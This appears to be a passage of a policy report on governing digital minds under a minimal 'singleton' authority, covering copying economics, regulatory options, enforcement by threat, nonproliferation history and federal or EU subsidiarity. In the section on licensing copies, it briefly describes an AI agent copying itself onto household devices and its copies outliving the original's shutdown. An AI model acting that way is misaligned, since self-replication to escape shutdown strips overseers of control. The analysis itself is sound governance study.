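*Y* = *A* *F*(*T*, *L*),

where *Y* is output, *A* is technology, *T* is land and *L* is labour. Technology hardly changed and land was scarce, so each extra worker added less than the one before, and the population grew until a worker produced just enough to live on. If output is proportional to *L*^0.7, for example, the wage is proportional to *L*^−0.3, and it halves each time the number of workers grows tenfold. For digital minds, according to a passage from Hanson's later work on the economics site Econlib, wages would fall to nearly the full cost of the hardware. That might be much less than a human needs for food.

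Total wealth would still rise. Hanson expects that people who owned shares, land or loans to the new minds could stop working and keep getting richer. The danger is greatest for humans who own nothing and live on their wages.

### Which minds multiply

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom focuses more on which kinds of mind would spread. One of his two scenarios, the "mindless outsourcers", ends in a rich, busy world where nobody is conscious. Uploaded people first buy an arithmetic module from a specialist firm, then a language module, and eventually one that manages their lives. Modules built to a common standard work better together, so minds that still do their own thinking are outcompeted by more efficient ones.

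In the "all-work-and-no-fun" scenario, the minds stay conscious but have no time for jokes, love or music. Those that multiply fastest spend their lives improving "the eighth decimal" of some measure of output.

Bostrom aims to undermine confidence that evolution will keep producing things we value. He thinks people today live in an unusual period, in which their desires no longer match what would give them the most descendants. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks constantly, but hardly anyone does. People also reproduce slowly enough for the economy to grow faster than the population. Copying digital minds would immediately remove this limit on population growth. The mismatch between desires and reproduction would also shrink over time, as minds that wanted more copies came to outnumber the rest.

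One hopeful reply is that evolution produced play and display in the first place, perhaps because they are hard to fake. A peacock must be healthy to survive with a huge tail. Bostrom answers that digital minds might not court one another, and that they could prove their qualities by letting an auditor inspect them. Such displays can also be worthless in themselves. At ceremonies of the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest, for instance, rival chiefs destroyed great quantities of property.

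Bostrom argues that preventing the unwanted types from arising would not work. Careful checking could make every copy exact, but minds also learn, add new abilities and combine modules, with results that nobody can fully predict. More importantly, the unwanted types could arise without any mutation. Some people alive now would happily upload themselves, make thousands of copies and give up leisure, and their copies would come to dominate. He sees no practical and ethical way to remove such people from the population.

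He therefore turns to changing what the economy rewards. Suppose a mindless worker produces 100 a year, a conscious one produces 80, and each costs 70 to run. The mindless worker has 30 left to spend on copies and the conscious one has 10. If there are equal numbers of each, a tax of 10 on every mindless worker can fund a subsidy of 10 for every conscious one, leaving both with 20. The tax preserves the mindless workers' extra output, which a ban would lose.

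A tax meant to favour conscious systems over unconscious ones would be hard to apply, because inspectors would have to tell them apart. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that people are unlikely to agree on which systems are conscious, and suggests that regulations should not depend on such agreement. An authority could instead tax all copying, which is easier to define, but this would slow the growth of both kinds without favouring the one we care about.

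### Income and votes

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) show in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that widely accepted principles cause problems even if no undesirable type of mind takes over. If everyone receives an equal basic income, fast-copying minds will drive it below what a human needs to survive. If the money goes where it does the most good, it may buy a digital mind another year of life rather than a human another day. And if each mind has a vote, the copies can rewrite the welfare system and property law.

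Shulman and Bostrom ask what people would do if anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would surely limit this, perhaps by making parents post a bond for each child's needs or by issuing a limited number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share their votes with their duplicates. Shulman and Bostrom think similar rules could be fair for digital minds because we would accept them for ourselves. Asking whether we would accept a rule for ourselves is a good test, since it rules out restricting a mind merely because it runs on silicon.

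Rules about copying digital minds would limit only the claims that arise from their numbers, not the claims of a single mind that gains far more than a human from the same resources. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* (2020) points out that Shulman and Bostrom sometimes conflate the two.

Bostrom and Shulman argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

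Forecasters disagree about how soon this could matter. Caviola and Saad asked 67 people, most of them experts in a relevant field, to assume that someone creates the first digital mind by 2040 using machine learning. The median respondent expected the combined welfare capacity of digital minds to match that of a billion humans within five years, and a trillion within ten. But the mean answer for a billion was 89 years, even excluding respondents who said it would never happen.

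Shiller (2026) estimates in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. He counts systems that behave as if they had goals and personalities, whether or not they are conscious. He expects demand to limit their number more than computing power does, with virtual friends and personal assistants probably the largest group. Growth would then be fairly modest, because each person wants a limited number of friends. Human demand would not limit the number of digital minds in this way if they could decide for themselves to make copies.

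Shiller also finds it hard to say what counts as one individual. A single model on one group of chips might talk to a hundred people as a hundred different friends, and an election official would have to decide whether it had one vote or a hundred.

### Six rules, from least to most intrusive

| Rule | What the authority must do | Could a lower-level unit adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce property only | Protect what each mind owns | Yes, and it would probably attract business |
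| Require an endowment | Check that each new mind has enough to live on | Probably, with somewhat slower growth |
| Fix voting weights | Keep a register of copies and divide the original's vote among them | Yes, for its own elections |
| Tax copying | Count new copies and collect the money | Yes, but its share of the world economy would probably shrink |
| License copying | Approve each copy and look for unlicensed ones | With difficulty, because copying would move abroad |
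| Cap copying | Set a total, allocate permits and enforce the limit | Only if it could accept falling far behind |

Even the first rule requires someone to decide what a new copy owns. In *New in Draft*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines that Shriya-1, who loves science and hates housework, makes a duplicate, Shriya-2, to do the chores. He suggests that Shriya-2 should perhaps get half of Shriya-1's money. This would itself discourage copying, since a billionaire who split her fortune equally at each of 33 doublings would leave each copy with about 12 cents.

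A more direct rule would require creators to endow each digital mind they make. If a mind costs $1,000 a year to run and savings earn 5%, its creator must set aside $20,000. Someone with a million dollars could then create 50 copies, and the population could not grow faster than the wealth available to endow it. This would protect a guaranteed minimum without limiting anyone who could pay. The unit adopting the rule would lose less growth than one might expect, because the money stays invested. But wages could still fall, since rich investors could endow as many workers as they liked.

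Fixed voting weights don't reduce a unit's output, so competition gives it no reason to abandon them. In the example, each copy would have one 8.6-billionth of a vote after 33 weeks. If a singleton's own assembly represented units by population, it would need a similar rule, like the one Forethought proposed for members of an AGI project. Otherwise, units could gain power by copying. Schwitzgebel suggests a milder rule, a waiting period before new copies can vote. This would stop someone from creating a million supporters just before an election, but not from creating them earlier. Sharing votes also fails when a company designs a million new minds from scratch, because they have no original whose vote they could share.

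These rules can be unjust to the minds themselves. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an imaginary AI with a mind much like a human adult's, who is subject to laws and economic rules but cannot vote. Giving her a billionth of a vote would hardly improve her position.

A country that taxes copying can fall behind even as it grows richer. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one doubles its output every year while the other taxes copying and grows by 50%. After ten years, the second country produces about 5% of their combined output, though its own output is about 58 times what it was at the start. Bostrom distinguishes this decline in a group's share from the kind in which the group loses its resources and dies out. He considers both disasters, because even in the first the faster group uses up resources that could have supported better lives. Someone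 who cared only about keeping their own way of life could accept a smaller share, provided nobody took what they had.

Unlike the milder rules, licences could stop people from creating minds likely to be miserable. But the authority would have to know what was running on private computers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes how an AI agent might copy itself onto other machines, including household devices, and how its unregistered copies might claim public funds after the original had been shut down. With no central point of control, nobody could switch them all off at once. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to monitor privately owned computers. They suggest sending in a digital inspector that reports any crimes and then erases its memory of everything else.

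A cap on copies needs the same surveillance and also creates disputes over permits. Hanson argued in 1994 that without a world government or strong agreements, some country would allow uploading anyway. A ban elsewhere would only delay it until computers were cheaper and the change more sudden. He preferred to tax copies and compensate people who lost their wages, though he noted that, if each copy is counted separately, this takes from the poor to pay the relatively rich.

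### Freedom and the minds nobody creates

Hanson has since become more hostile to control. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he says that keeping digital minds obedient and stopping their cultures from changing looks a lot like slavery. He welcomes fierce competition among them because he thinks human culture is drifting into habits that will shrink the population and stall innovation. His point about obedience is strong, but requiring parents to provide for their children is not slavery. His case for competition is weaker, since a culture can be good at multiplying and still be bad to live in.

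A cap also prevents some minds from ever existing, and moral views differ on whether that matters. If a singleton allows ten billion digital minds when there was room for ten trillion happy ones, this is an enormous loss on some views. On others, we owe nothing to people we might have created. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of the second view would also give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. On a third group of views, we have strong reasons to avoid creating miserable lives but none to create happy ones, which would favour licences over a cap. A singleton that imposed one number on everyone would settle this dispute by force, whereas an endowment rule would leave most of the decision to the people paying for the new minds.

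### Doubts about selection

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life. If he is right, much of Hanson's detailed picture of a lively society of copies is wrong, and Bostrom's fear of a world without fun becomes more plausible. Hanson thinks minds that copied themselves just for the sake of it would lose out in the long run, because they would earn less on their investments than minds that copied only when it was profitable. This is a reason to doubt that the weekly doubling would continue regardless of income, but it wouldn't stop wages from falling.

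Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, notes that many societies today keep customs and laws that put them at a disadvantage. He warns that this may not last, because technology has been changing too fast for competition to weed out everything inefficient, and competition might catch up if progress slowed. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land, and over thousands of years they took over almost everywhere.

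That example also supports people who think secure property rights would be enough. Nobody enforced the hunter-gatherers' claims to their land. If someone had, the hunter-gatherers might have survived as a small minority among the farmers. In another post on Econlib, Caplan says he agrees with Hanson that humans could keep a high standard of living while vastly more numerous machines earned only enough to subsist. Bostrom's doubts about relying on markets still apply, including the worry that powerful newcomers would get the law changed in their favour.

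Assadi lists three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or defences so good that a small community can ignore its rivals. A minimal singleton could provide something like those defences by protecting every unit's territory and property. Each unit could then choose its own rules on copying and accept whatever share of the world economy resulted. But the fastest copier might eventually become strong enough to challenge the singleton.

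### What would decide it

The most useful fact would be how the cost of running one more mind compares with what it earns. If a digital worker cost $10,000 a year and the billionth one earned $5,000, copying for profit would stop without any rule. If it cost $100, copying could continue until wages were far too low for a human to live on. As companies deploy more AI systems, researchers could track both figures and check whether output rises fast enough to keep average income from falling.

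Who makes the copies would also matter. If owners make them to meet demand, as Shiller expects, a government could regulate a fairly small number of companies. But if the minds can copy themselves onto any computer, enforcing licences and caps would require searches almost everywhere.

Whether the singleton must regulate copying depends most on what happens to the first countries that tax or license it. If copying moved abroad but those countries stayed rich and safe, the singleton could let countries choose their own rules and enforce only property rights. If faster-growing neighbours bought up those countries' energy supplies, got their laws changed or threatened them until they gave up the rules, the singleton would have to set a common rule. The mildest rule to try first would be to require people to provide an endowment for each copy they make, but this would work only if inspectors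 could find the copies made without one.

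## How an enforcer shapes decisions without intervening

A singleton that let each country make its own rules on copying digital minds might still influence those rules. If a government expected the singleton to step in once copies multiplied too fast, it might limit copying first. The singleton would then never have to act, and the country would seem to outsiders to be governing itself.

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1991), in *Die Handlungsfähigkeit des Staates am Ende des zwanzigsten Jahrhunderts*, calls this kind of bargaining negotiation "in the shadow of hierarchy". A state could impose a result on the other parties but prefers to reach an agreement, because it lacks information or wants to avoid political trouble. Because a result could be imposed, even one that would be bad for everyone, the parties no longer gain by being stubborn and do better by looking for a solution.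 In the European Community, for example, government ministers kept deciding unanimously after a new rule allowed decisions by qualified majority, but they negotiated faster.

### The override that never happens

Suppose a government can choose any policy from 0 to 10. It prefers 0, while an enforcer above it prefers 10, and each loses one point for every step between the policy and its preference. Once the government has chosen a policy *x*, the enforcer can replace it with 10, but this costs the enforcer *c* points in money, soldiers or goodwill. It will override only if 10 − *x* is greater than *c*, so the government does best to choose

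*x* = 10 − *c*, or 0 if *c* is more than 10.

If the enforcer would lose 3 by overriding a policy, the government chooses 7. If the government chose 6, the enforcer would lose 4 by accepting it, so it would override and the government would end up with 10.

| Cost of overriding | Government's choice | Number of overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 or more | 0 | 0 |

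The enforcer overrides no one in any row, yet it gets nearly everything it wants in the first row and nothing in the last, so counting overrides would not reveal its influence. A singleton could go a century without overruling anyone and still have shaped most of the laws made under it.

A mandate could protect people from a very capable singleton by making it harder to override governments on some subjects than on others. Suppose stopping dangerous germ research takes the singleton 1 unit of effort, but changing a school curriculum would take 12, because its own officers would refuse an order outside the mandate. Governments would then give way on germs and ignore the singleton's opinions about schools. A mandate is credible if it makes overrides outside it difficult. People who object to domination even without interference would also require that the singleton be unable to make those overrides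 easier, for instance by replacing the officers with machines.

Governments may also give way more than they need to if they don't know how much an override would cost the enforcer. Suppose the cost is 8, but the government thinks there is a probability *p* that it is only 3. Choosing 7 is safe in either case and loses the government 7 points. Choosing 2 loses it 2 points if the cost is 8 and 10 points if the cost is 3, for an expected loss of 2 + 8*p*. This is more than 7 when *p* is above 5/8, so a government that thinks a cost of 3 is 70% likely will choose 7, five steps further than necessary. This gives an enforcer that wants more influence a reason to keep its mandate vague.

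Poland may be an example. In December 1981 its leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, declared martial law and crushed the Solidarity trade union. He later said he had done so to prevent a Soviet invasion, but three days before the declaration Soviet leaders had privately ruled out sending troops. Historians disagree about whether he expected an invasion.

### Laws that the European Union threatened to pass

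Héritier and Lehmkuhl, in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, use several studies of European regulation to examine when threats to legislate work. Companies' responses depend on how likely they think legislation is and what they expect it to contain. A threat is weaker when the authorities behind it disagree. Héritier and Lehmkuhl also expect authorities to have less control over highly technical subjects, and more when they monitor companies.

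*New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) examines the makers of paper and of PVC, a common plastic. The PVC industry faced the threat of a new law, the paper industry faced the threat of stricter existing rules, and both chose to regulate themselves instead. The threat was less credible than it could have been because the European Commission's environment department wanted legislation while its enterprise department preferred self-regulation.

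The Commission then did little to monitor the industries or penalise failure. Self-regulation worked poorly for PVC and better for paper, where market incentives were strong. The threat of legislation was enough to get promises from the PVC makers, but not to make them keep those promises. The threat seems to have influenced only how the industries handled waste and recycling, which the laws they wanted to avoid would have covered.

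The European Commission's influence spread a little further in energy, where it worked out market rules with regulators and companies at a forum in Florence. Throughout, it kept open the threat of acting alone if they reached a deadlock. It could use its general competition powers as well as its powers over energy, which Héritier and Lehmkuhl describe as a double shadow. An authority that holds powers for two purposes can use both in one negotiation, which is a reason to give a minimal singleton as few powers as possible, even if each seems harmless.

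### How the United States inhibited its allies

The United States has used far stronger pressure to stop other countries getting nuclear weapons. Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, describes methods including treaties, security guarantees, sanctions and preventive military action. The United States used them on allies as well as enemies, partly to protect itself from nuclear attack and partly to keep its freedom of action. The second motive matters here because a protector has more influence over an ally that cannot defend itself.

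South Korea began its weapons programme after it started to doubt American protection. In 1970 President Nixon announced that he would withdraw a combat division, cutting the American force there from about 61,000 troops to 40,000. According to *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018), South Korea was working on a bomb by 1972. It also arranged to buy the design of a French reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel.

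The Americans discovered the programme in late 1974. They threatened to block loans for a nuclear power station, and the American ambassador asked whether South Korea was prepared to risk its wider partnership with the United States. A British diplomat recorded him as saying he had orders to threaten to end all economic aid and remove American nuclear weapons from the country. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, and France withdrew from the reprocessing deal.

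This success was incomplete. The programme was at an early stage, which made it easier to stop, and the Americans also had to reassure South Korea that their remaining troops would stay. When President Carter later planned to withdraw them all, South Korean officials again hinted at building a bomb. Experiments that broke the country's agreements with inspectors continued into the early 1980s.

Lanoszka argues that threatening to abandon an ally can backfire, because allies often want nuclear weapons out of fear of being abandoned. Economic and technological pressure avoids this problem, but it lets the protector influence much more than the ally's weapons policy. The Americans used South Korea's need for electricity and credit to change its nuclear policy, and they could have used the same dependence to demand other concessions.

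American influence did reach other parts of South Korea's foreign policy. At one point South Korea had about 50,000 soldiers fighting in Vietnam, partly because its government hoped this would keep American troops in Korea, but also because it received more American aid and shared the aim of stopping communism. At home, President Park Chung-hee kept his military dictatorship and an economy in which the state directed much of industry.

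Taiwan moved towards nuclear weapons after China's first test in 1964. In the 1970s the Americans threatened its civilian nuclear programme, which depended on them for fuel, and Taiwan promised in 1976 to give up reprocessing, but secret work continued. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected, American pressure led Taiwan to close the research reactor that could have supplied its plutonium. The Americans made extensive demands on Taiwan's nuclear research but did not decide how Taiwan was governed, and its rulers kept martial law until 1987.

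These two cases may mislead us about how well the threats worked, because the most successful threats leave no case to study. Suppose ten governments want a bomb and sanctions would badly hurt eight of them. Those eight never start. The other two go ahead because they can live with sanctions, and the sanctions fail to stop them. The record would show two failures and no successes, though the threat prevented eight programmes.

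*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, argues that American sanctions since the late 1970s have deterred governments from starting nuclear weapons programmes, though they have failed to stop programmes already under way. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple had done so since. Countries that depended more on the United States were less likely to start one.

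The correlation with dependence supports Miller's explanation, since a general loss of interest in nuclear weapons would not by itself produce that correlation. But Lanoszka doubts that the pressure on South Korea and Taiwan sent a clear warning to others, because the Americans kept it quiet. He also finds that Japan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976 largely for its own reasons, while the Americans held back from using their leverage. The model has the same difficulty, since a government may choose 7 because it fears the enforcer or because it prefers 7 anyway.

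David Lake argues in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009) that relationships between dominant and weaker states involve authority as well as threats. The dominant state provides security and order, and weaker states accept its right to some obedience in return. He found that countries more subordinate to the United States spent less on defence, were more open to trade and more often joined American-led wars. Protecting other states may therefore give a dominant state influence over their decisions about trade and war without separate threats about either. However, countries that already agreed with the United States may also have been more willing to accept its protection.

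Lake sees this authority as a bargain in which the dominant state has to show restraint to keep the other side's consent. A singleton would have less reason to show restraint, because nobody could turn to a rival protector.

### Freedom under a guarantee

An enforcer can also give people below it more freedom. A government that fears invasion may have to conscript its young people, keep factories near the capital and tolerate a neighbour's insults. It can stop doing these things if it trusts a backstop enforcer, an authority that acts only when lower-level units fail at a specified task. The emergency-only superpower would be one.

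A computer simulation by Scharpf and Mohr (1994), in *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks*, gives some support to this argument. Eight players each had three options, with randomly chosen payoffs. Some players formed a coalition and chose the combination of options that was best for it. When outsiders could respond freely, their countermoves reduced the gains. In another version, a rule stopped the coalition from leaving any outsider worse off without compensation. Coalitions of only two or three players then achieved about two-thirds to three-quarters of the highest possible total payoff.

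The players in the simulation did not have to enforce this rule themselves. In the real world somebody would have to, and a singleton that protected every country's territory could partly enforce it. One drawback of the rule is that it protects whatever people already have, including what they took unfairly. In the simulation, vetoes also blocked most improvements when players started out reasonably well off and coalitions could not pay compensation.

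Small states under American protection have often kept unusual institutions and policies. Palau, a Pacific country of fewer than 20,000 people, leaves its defence to the United States but has a council of traditional chiefs that advises its president. New Zealand barred nuclear-armed ships in the 1980s and kept the ban even after the United States suspended its promise to defend the country.

Palau had a harder time with its own ban. Its constitution restricted nuclear weapons, and the Americans wanted access for their ships. In repeated referendums, a majority of voters supported a defence agreement allowing this, but never the 75% required. In 1992 voters amended the constitution to require only a simple majority, and they approved the agreement the next year. The Americans did not invade or overrule anyone, but Palau still changed its constitution on a matter close to the guarantee. It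 kept its chiefs, whose role did not interfere with the American navy.

Other protectors have been much less tolerant. The Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 to end political reforms, although Czechoslovak leaders had promised to stay in the Soviet alliance. Whether a guarantor leaves institutions alone depends a good deal on what it fears. A singleton that worried about losing its supremacy might see a free press or an independent army as the beginning of a challenge.

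A guarantee also has to be believable. *Strategic Stability and Nuclear Salience* (Petersson Ivre, 2025) reports that Japan and South Korea see American nuclear protection weakening and are reconsidering the role of nuclear weapons in their own security. If governments expected a singleton to hesitate in an emergency, they would have a similar reason to arm themselves, and the singleton would have to watch them more closely.

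### What would limit the spillover

Publishing the triggers for intervention would reduce the uncertainty that makes governments concede more than they need to. For example, a charter could allow intervention only if a country held a listed germ outside a licensed laboratory and failed to destroy it within 30 days of a warning. A government that wanted to change its schools or criticise the singleton would then know that neither would trigger intervention. But a precise rule is easier to evade, and like any fixed list, it would not cover dangers invented after it was written.

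A separate body could decide whether a trigger had been met, so that the enforcer couldn't invent an excuse. Dividing authority this way might weaken enforcement within the mandate, much as the quarrel inside the Commission weakened its threat to the PVC industry. The body should therefore rule only on the facts, by a fixed deadline, and leave the response to the enforcer. It would also need some control over the means of enforcement, such as half of the codes that activate the enforcer's weapons, because otherwise the enforcer could ignore it with little consequence.

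Neither measure would stop the enforcer from using a lawful power to bargain over unrelated matters. Suppose a singleton licenses vaccine factories, and a delay would leave a government 4 points worse off. An official hints that the licence will come sooner if the government changes its fishing policy. The government would be willing to move up to four steps on fishing to avoid the delay, even if the singleton would lose far more than it could gain by overriding that policy directly. The singleton would need a rule against using its power over one matter to bargain over another.

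A singleton's spending needs a similar rule. Héritier and Lehmkuhl note that bodies set up to govern one sector cannot move resources between policy areas. If a singleton's inspection budget could pay only for inspections, the singleton could not use that money to reward governments that pleased it in other ways.

A ban on linking subjects would rule out package deals, which can produce agreements that would otherwise fail. Scharpf explains that parties can combine projects so that someone who loses from one gains from another. For instance, a poor country might accept expensive inspections in return for easier access to foreign markets. The charter could let other governments offer such deals and forbid only the enforcer from doing so.

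Keeping to one subject can also make enforcement more effective. Miller (2019) suggests that American policymakers should put nonproliferation ahead of other disputes, instead of lifting sanctions only after a country has changed its behaviour in many areas. A government has little reason to give up a weapons programme if it expects the sanctions to continue for other reasons.

Hints are harder to police than written demands, since the government may understand what the official wants even if the official never mentions fishing. The charter could set a deadline for every licence decision and grant the licence automatically if the singleton missed it. It could also require the singleton to publish how long each application took. If countries that criticised the singleton waited 200 days for a licence and its supporters waited 40 for the same kind of factory, people would have evidence of pressure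 even though the singleton had never overruled anyone.

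## What federal and layered systems show about diversity under a top authority

No singleton has ever existed, so nobody can check how often singletons keep a promise to leave lower-level units alone. The nearest evidence comes from federations and the European Union, where people live under two or more levels of authority. Some of the higher authorities have grown enormously, while others have stayed fairly small for generations.

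### Dividing the final say

*Federalism* (Føllesdal 2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a federal order as a combination of shared rule and self-rule. In this form of layered sovereignty, the central government and the member units each have the final say on some subjects, and usually neither can change the division alone. In Canada, for example, the federal parliament decides what counts as a crime, and the provinces decide how to run schools. A unitary state such as France can also give its regions many powers, but its parliament can take them back. A singleton that could rewrite its own charter would be more like France, because it could take back powers it had delegated.

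The centre is weaker in a confederation than in a federation, because members can typically leave, veto many decisions and withhold money. Føllesdal classes the American states before their present constitution, Switzerland until 1847 and, with some reservations, today's European Union as confederations.

Føllesdal describes subsidiarity as leaving authority with the member units unless the centre would achieve certain goals more effectively. E-International Relations explains that this puts the burden of proof on the centre. But the principle does not specify which goals count or who applies it, and a singleton that judged its own effectiveness could easily meet that burden.

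Drawing on Føllesdal, Rost gives a second reason to keep decisions local, which is that people value governing themselves even when someone else would do it better. This reason matters more as the top authority becomes more capable, because effectiveness alone would favor letting a superintelligent machine run every school board.

### Single-purpose bodies

A minimal singleton would have few functions, so it might seem more like a water board than a national government. In *Unraveling the Central State, but How?* (2003), Hooghe and Marks distinguish these two kinds of authority. General-purpose governments handle many subjects, exist at only a few levels and last a long time. Task-specific bodies do one job, overlap freely, and come and go as people need them.

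Task-specific bodies are very common. The United States had 12,340 special districts in 1952 and 35,356 in 2002, and 91% of them had a single function, such as fire protection or running a cemetery. In the Swiss canton of Zurich, 178 associations of local communities provided services such as hospitals and rubbish collection in 1994. These numbers are encouraging evidence that people who want a new service often create a new body instead of enlarging an old one.

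However, special districts have general-purpose governments above them, which can abolish them or settle their disputes. A minimal singleton would be a task-specific body with nothing above it. To stay supreme for long, it would also have to be harder to close down than a special district such as a water board. Of 1,063 intergovernmental organisations that existed in 1981, only 723 (68%) still existed a decade later. About the same share of American federal agencies survived for fifty years.

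A body with narrow powers can also gain broad ones. Six countries founded the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951 to manage two industries, and it grew into a union with laws on bank deposits and bathing water. Føllesdal notes that cooperation in one field can create demand for cooperation in others, so federations often centralise gradually.

### From railway rates to a farmer's chickens

The American federal government's spending has grown from about 3% of national output in the 1920s to about 23% now. Much of the growth came with the Depression, the Second World War and later programmes such as health insurance for the elderly. A constitutional amendment in 1913 had made it much easier for the federal government to tax incomes, and from 1937 the Supreme Court interpreted Congress's powers far more broadly.

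The constitution lets Congress regulate commerce "among the several States". In 1895 the Court held that refining sugar was manufacturing and not commerce, so Congress could not use this power to break up a company that controlled nearly all the country's refineries. Later cases removed this limit in steps:

1. In 1914 the Court let federal regulators control railway rates within Texas, because cheap local rates put shippers in neighbouring Louisiana at a disadvantage.
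2. In 1937 it let Congress regulate labour relations in a steelworks, because a strike there could disrupt trade between states.
3. In 1941 it let Congress set minimum wages and maximum hours for workers who made goods for sale in other states.
4. In 1942 it let Congress limit the wheat a farmer grew to feed his own animals.

The Court did not move steadily in this direction. In 1918, for example, it struck down a law against trade in goods made with child labour. But each of the four decisions needed only a small extension of reasoning the Court had already accepted.

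The farmer in the Supreme Court case *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) kept cows and chickens in Ohio. The government had allotted him 11.1 acres of wheat, but he sowed 23. At his normal yield of 20.1 bushels an acre, the extra land would produce about 239 bushels. According to Levy's *Wickard v. Filburn*, a worldwide glut had cut the world price to 40 cents a bushel, while the government was supporting a domestic price of $1.16. The government could not keep the price that high if farmers grew as much as they liked.

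Filburn argued that Congress could not regulate wheat he grew for use on his own farm. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Congress could regulate even a local activity that was not commerce if it had "a substantial economic effect on interstate commerce". A farmer who grows wheat for his chickens doesn't buy it, and Ballotpedia's *Wickard v. Filburn* explains that the Court considered the combined effect of many farmers doing the same, though Filburn's own 239 bushels had practically no effect. According to Teaching American History's *Wickard v. Filburn*, the Court did not again strike down a major federal law for exceeding the commerce power until 1995.

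The same reasoning would give a singleton even broader power. The Court had to add up the effects of thousands of farmers to find a substantial effect, whereas one person with an engineered germ could cause a pandemic alone. If a charter let the singleton regulate anything that substantially affected the risk of a pandemic, its inspectors could enter school laboratories and home breweries without having to add up their effects. A safer charter would also require the singleton to prove that the particular activity was dangerous and that the local government could not control it.

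American states still differ widely, despite the growth of the centre. Some execute murderers and others have abolished the death penalty, and several have no income tax. In 2005 the Court relied on *Wickard* to hold that Congress could ban cannabis that patients in California grew at home, although state law allowed it. Most states have legalised medical cannabis anyway. The federal government has too few agents to arrest millions of users, and the Court has held that it cannot order state police to do the work. Diversity survives here because enforcement would take more police than the centre has, even though the centre has the legal power to end it. A singleton that used machines as police might not have this shortage.

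### Taxes that expire

Switzerland's 26 cantons run their own schools and police and set their own taxes. The federal government accounts for only about a third of public spending. The constitution caps the federal income tax at 11.5%, and the power to levy it expires at the end of 2035 unless voters renew it. The federal government can gain a new power only through a constitutional amendment, which must win a majority of voters nationally and in most cantons.

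Swiss voters do more than judges to restrain the federal government. Judges must apply federal laws even if they think those laws exceed the constitution, but citizens who object to a new law can force a national vote on it by collecting 50,000 signatures. John Stuart Mill thought a federation needed an umpire independent of both levels of government, but Føllesdal reports that many scholars find courts in this role tend to favour the centre. Swiss voters have also approved many new federal powers since 1848, though the need to ask them has slowed the process.

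The Swiss cantons have kept their variety without a right to leave. In 1847 the other cantons defeated a separate league of seven Catholic ones in a war that lasted less than a month. The survival of that variety is mildly encouraging, since a singleton could not let units leave either. But the Swiss have neighbouring countries to move to and compare themselves with, which people under a global singleton would not.

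Local autonomy has also protected injustice. Appenzell Innerrhoden, a small rural canton, did not let women vote on cantonal matters until Switzerland's highest court ordered it to in 1990. A singleton that only prevented wars and plagues would have left those women without a vote.

### A small budget and many rules

The European Union's budget is only about 1% of its members' combined national income, and the members must agree unanimously on how much money it can raise. The EU has no army, and national officials carry out most of its laws.

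Yet the EU regulates chemicals, data protection, food labels and advanced AI models across its member states. Rules cost little to write, and companies and national governments pay most of the cost of following them. Limiting a singleton's budget might therefore restrict its army while leaving it free to issue as many rules as it liked.

Emergencies can loosen financial limits too. In the European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025), members objected to the legal basis of a plan to mobilise €800 billion for defence. The sum was more than four times the EU's annual budget, though much of it was to be national spending. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had based the plan on a treaty article that is meant for exceptional crises and gives the Parliament no vote.

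### How national parliaments can object

The EU's treaties include a subsidiarity test. Outside the few fields that belong to it exclusively, the EU may act only if its members cannot sufficiently achieve the goal themselves and the EU can achieve it better. Since 2009, national parliaments have been able to object to a draft law that they think fails this test. The European Union's *Protocol (No 2) on the Application of the Principles of Subsidiarity* (2016) sets out the procedure, which works as follows when the Commission proposes the law:

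1. The Commission sends the draft to every national parliament, with a detailed statement of why the EU needs to act.
2. Any parliament, or either chamber of one, has eight weeks to send a "reasoned opinion" explaining why the draft fails the test. Each country has two votes, which its chambers share if it has two.
3. If the objections carry a third of all votes, the Commission must review the draft. For police and criminal justice, a quarter is enough. The Commission can keep, change or withdraw the draft, but must give reasons. People call this a yellow card.
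4. If the objections carry a majority of votes, the Commission must again review the draft and, if it keeps it, justify that choice. The EU's legislators then consider the objections before going further. Either 55% of the members of the Council, where national governments vote, or a majority of votes in the European Parliament can end the proposal. This stronger "orange card" applies only under the ordinary legislative procedure.
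5. Once a law has passed, a government can challenge it in the EU's Court of Justice, including on behalf of its parliament. The EU's Committee of the Regions can also challenge some laws.

National parliaments cannot veto anything by this route, however many of them object.

National parliaments issued the first yellow card in 2012, against Monti II, a draft regulation on the right to strike. Trade unions feared that earlier court rulings had put companies' freedom to do business across borders above the right to strike, and the Commission wanted to make clear that neither took priority over the other. Twelve national parliaments or chambers objected, with 19 of the 54 votes, one more than a yellow card required, according to the European Committee of the Regions' *Early Warning System*.

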